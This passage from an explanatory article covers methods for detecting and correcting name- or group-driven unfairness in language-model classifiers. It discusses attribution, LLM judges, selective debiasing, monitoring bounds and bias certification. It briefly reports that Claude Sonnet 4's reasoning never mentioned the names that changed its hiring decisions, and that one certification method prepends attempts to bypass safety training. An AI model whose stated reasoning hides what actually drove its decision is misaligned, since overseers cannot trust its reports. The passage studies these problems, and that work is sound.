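In a small study by the same researchers, annotators read 48 comments about black or white people that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly. They saw which words had influenced each prediction, according to several attribution methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings had a correlation with individual unfairness of 0.43 for the absolute value of occlusion, 0.40 for attention, and only 0.12 for input times gradient (length), although the annotators found that last method the easiest to interpret. Four of the six annotators said that scores without a sign helped them more. The annotators always saw an explanation before rating, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done without one.

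Wang and colleagues also tried language models as judges of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 race predictions. They asked the judge either whether stereotypes had influenced the answer or which five words had influenced it most. In the second case, they flagged the answer if any of the five was a sensitive word. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Detector | Predictions flagged | Average IU, flagged | Average IU, not flagged | Share of total IU in flagged cases |
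|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |
| Gradient, length | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |

Qwen3-4B almost never flagged its own predictions as biased, and the ones it did flag were much fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 30 times as many parameters, did better but still missed most of the unfairness.

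Current models may be better at judging whether a decision is unfair, but a judge that sees only one version of a text lacks the most useful evidence, which is the model's answer to the other version. A model's own explanation is a weak substitute. In the hiring tests, Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning never mentioned the names that had changed its decisions.

### Running times

Wang and colleagues timed the attribution methods on a data-centre GPU, in seconds per comment:

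| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.237 |
| Attention weights | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 1.784 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 4.204 |
| Progressive inference | | 0.068 |

The swap test was not timed, but the table allows a rough estimate. Progressive inference takes about 0.07 seconds on Qwen3-4B and uses a single forward pass, so one pass takes at most about that long. A swap test with two groups needs two passes, or about 0.14 seconds, which is less than the gradient method takes. With three groups the two methods take similar times, and with more groups the gradient method is faster.

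Occlusion looks slow here, probably because the program hid every word in turn. Hiding only the sensitive words would take one extra pass per word, so checking a comment with one such word would take as long as a two-group swap test.

Attribution is of little use with Qwen3-4B when there are only two groups. Attention weights and progressive inference are faster than the direct test, but their correlations with IU for race were only 0.14 and 0.025, whereas the direct test measures IU itself. Attribution makes more sense when there are dozens of groups, or when a swap would produce nonsense. The gradient method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

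### Using attribution to find proxies

Attribution can also cover words that nobody thought to list. Krishna, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*, train a second classifier to guess a person's gender from the text. They then combine two gradients for each word, one showing how strongly it affects the decision and one showing how strongly it affects the guess about gender:

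$$P = \sum_i v_i \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Here $x_i$ is one input feature (a coordinate of a word's vector), $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$ out of $K$ classes, and $v_i$ is the weight from the gender classifier. A word such as "volleyball" adds to the score if it both suggests gender and influences the decision.

The researchers asked crowd workers whether 900 predictions from a profession classifier and 900 from a toxicity classifier were biased. The change in output after a gender swap correlated with the workers' answers at 0.33 for professions and 0.21 for toxicity. The best version of the new score, which also accounted for the size of the word vectors, reached 0.44 for professions and 0.37 for toxicity.

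The researchers chose 1,800 predictions that were all wrong, because they expected to find more bias among errors, so the result may not hold for correct predictions. The workers saw only the text and the label, so they could recognise a mistake that fits a stereotype, such as calling a female dentist a nurse, but could not tell what had caused it. The method needs gender labels to train the second classifier, and it becomes less accurate if that classifier is biased. Krishna and colleagues add that the absolute value of the score is hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to set a threshold for flagging.

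### False alarms when unfair decisions are rare

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Let $b$ be the share of decisions that are unfair, $s$ the share of unfair decisions that the detector catches, and $r$ the share of fair decisions that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + r\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose that an invented detector has $s = 0.9$ and $r = 0.1$ and checks 10,000 decisions:

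| Unfair decisions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 | 300 | 700 | 79% |

If 1% of decisions are unfair, a reviewer would have to read about twelve flagged cases to find one unfair decision. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of fair decisions. Debiasing increases the share of false flags because it leaves fewer unfair decisions to find.

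An operator can avoid most of this work by running the swap test on the flagged cases before anyone reads them. This would remove the 990 false alarms, but the 10 missed cases would still be missed. Computing gradients first and testing only the 1,080 flagged cases saves time only if there are enough groups. At the speeds estimated above for Qwen3-4B, this would take about 41 minutes with two groups, compared with about 23 minutes for testing all 10,000 decisions directly. With 50 groups, it would take less than two hours, compared with more than nine hours for the direct test.

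### Correcting only the flagged decisions

A flag can trigger an automatic correction. Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing*, compute two predictions for each text. One comes from the original model and the other from the same model after LEACE, the linear method for erasing group information from internal vectors. They measure how far apart the two are with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

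$$U = \sum_{c} p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the original probability of class $c$ and $q_c$ the probability after erasure. If erasing the group information changes the probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, $U$ is 0.23. If it changes them only to 88% and 12%, $U$ is 0.002. The system uses the debiased prediction for the texts with the highest $U$ and keeps the original for the rest. (The published formula for this step has the two cases the wrong way round.)

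The researchers tested this on biographies from two professions and on happy and sad tweets in two dialects of English. Their fairness score measures how equal the true positive rates are across groups, and 100 is best.

| Method | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 90.4 | 96.7 | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| LEACE on every text | 77.3 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 73.0 |
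| LEACE on selected texts | 96.7 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 73.7 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 95.8 | 95.2 | 85.5 | 74.8 |

On biographies, with an imbalanced test set, applying LEACE to every text ruined the classifier, but applying it selectively came close to the results of retraining. Choosing texts by $U$ worked about as well there as choosing those the model was least sure about. On tweets, with a balanced test set, choosing by $U$ worked much better. Kuzmin and colleagues measured only group fairness, so it is unclear whether the corrected decisions depend less on each person's group.

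*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for generative models. It trains a linear classifier to predict, from the model's internal vector just before it answers, whether the answer will follow a stereotype. If the predicted probability of an unbiased answer is below 50%, the program adds a fixed steering vector to the activations in one middle layer. This vector is the average difference between the activations for unbiased and biased answers to 110 questions from the BBQ benchmark.

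Steering every answer reduced stereotyping too, but it often pushed the model into mistakes. The table shows accuracy on BBQ in percent, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | No steering | Steering every answer | Steering flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 |

These gains probably overstate how well the method would work on other data, because the detector's training data came from the same 58,492 BBQ questions that Li and colleagues used for the test. On a different benchmark, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, Llama 3's score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. The detector also looks for stereotyped answers, not for answers that would change after a swap, so it could miss a hiring decision that depends on a name but fits no stereotype.

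An older method changes all the scores together instead of waiting for a flag. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, choose new scores $f_i$ that stay close to the model's original scores $\hat y_i$ but vary less between similar texts:

$$\min_f \; \sum_i (f_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} (f_i - f_j)^2$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is high when texts $i$ and $j$ are similar in the ways that matter for the task, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the smoothing is. For two texts with a weight of 1, the difference between their scores shrinks by a factor of $1 + 2\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, both scores approach their average, so averaging over swapped copies is the extreme case of smoothing.

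Petersen and colleagues applied this smoothing method to a BERT toxicity detector and tried 50 identity words in each comment. Smoothing raised the share of comments whose label stayed the same for all 50 words from 61% to 84%, and lowered accuracy, averaged over the two classes, from 80.9% to 80.3%. The method needs a measure of similarity between texts and a batch of other texts to compare with, which a moderation system has but a single chatbot user does not.

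Human review suits decisions that no formula can settle, such as whether a patient's sex should have changed the diagnosis. A reviewer should see the outputs for both versions of the text side by side, since each explanation can look reasonable by itself. But reviewers have their own biases, and they cannot keep up if most flags are false alarms.

### Monitors and certificates

An operator who cannot test every decision can test a random sample as decisions arrive and keep a running estimate of the flip rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error. After $n$ independent cases, the observed rate is within

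$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. For 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.4 points after 10,000.

A monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the estimate looks bad needs a wider margin, because every check is another chance of a false alarm. If it checks 100 times, dividing $\delta$ by 100 keeps the overall chance of error below 5% and widens the margin at 1,000 cases to 6.4 points. The guarantee also assumes that neither the model nor the kind of text changes, so the operator has to start again after an update.

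A certificate gives a similar guarantee before the model goes into use. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention and puts randomly drawn text in front of them, including attempts to bypass the model's safety training. From a sample of responses, it calculates an interval that very probably contains the model's true chance of responding without bias.

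The sample size limits how strong such a certificate can be. If a tester finds no biased response in 50 random trials, the standard exact method (a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval) gives a lower limit of only 92.9% for the true rate of unbiased responses. With no biased response in 1,000 trials, the lower limit is 99.6%. Both figures apply only to prompts like those in the sample, and they are only as reliable as the method used to judge whether a response is biased.

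Monitors and certificates describe a rate across many decisions. A flip rate below 1% is reassuring for an employer, but a rejected applicant can't tell from it whether her name changed the outcome. She would need a swap test on her own application to find out.

### Is detection still necessary?

Wang and colleagues argue that detection matters because no debiasing method improved every fairness measure. This is a weaker reason to detect individual unfairness (IU) than it seems, since CDA lowered IU in every comparison they made, and averaging the outputs removes it completely for the swapped words. The problem that often remains is a gap in error rates between groups, which checks on single decisions do not reveal. The researchers could predict such gaps from reliance scores no better than chance.

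For a classifier with a known list of group words, preventing unfair decisions by averaging seems better than detecting them. The swap test and the average need the same model calls, so an operator who can test every decision could correct them all with no extra calls. Averaging also produces no false alarms and needs no threshold.

Detection is more useful where averaging is impossible or unwise, as with long answers or questions where the group may be relevant. It is also the only option for people outside the organisation that runs the model, who cannot retrain it or average its scores. A regulator or rejected applicant with permission to submit test cases could check whether the same application gets a different answer under another name.
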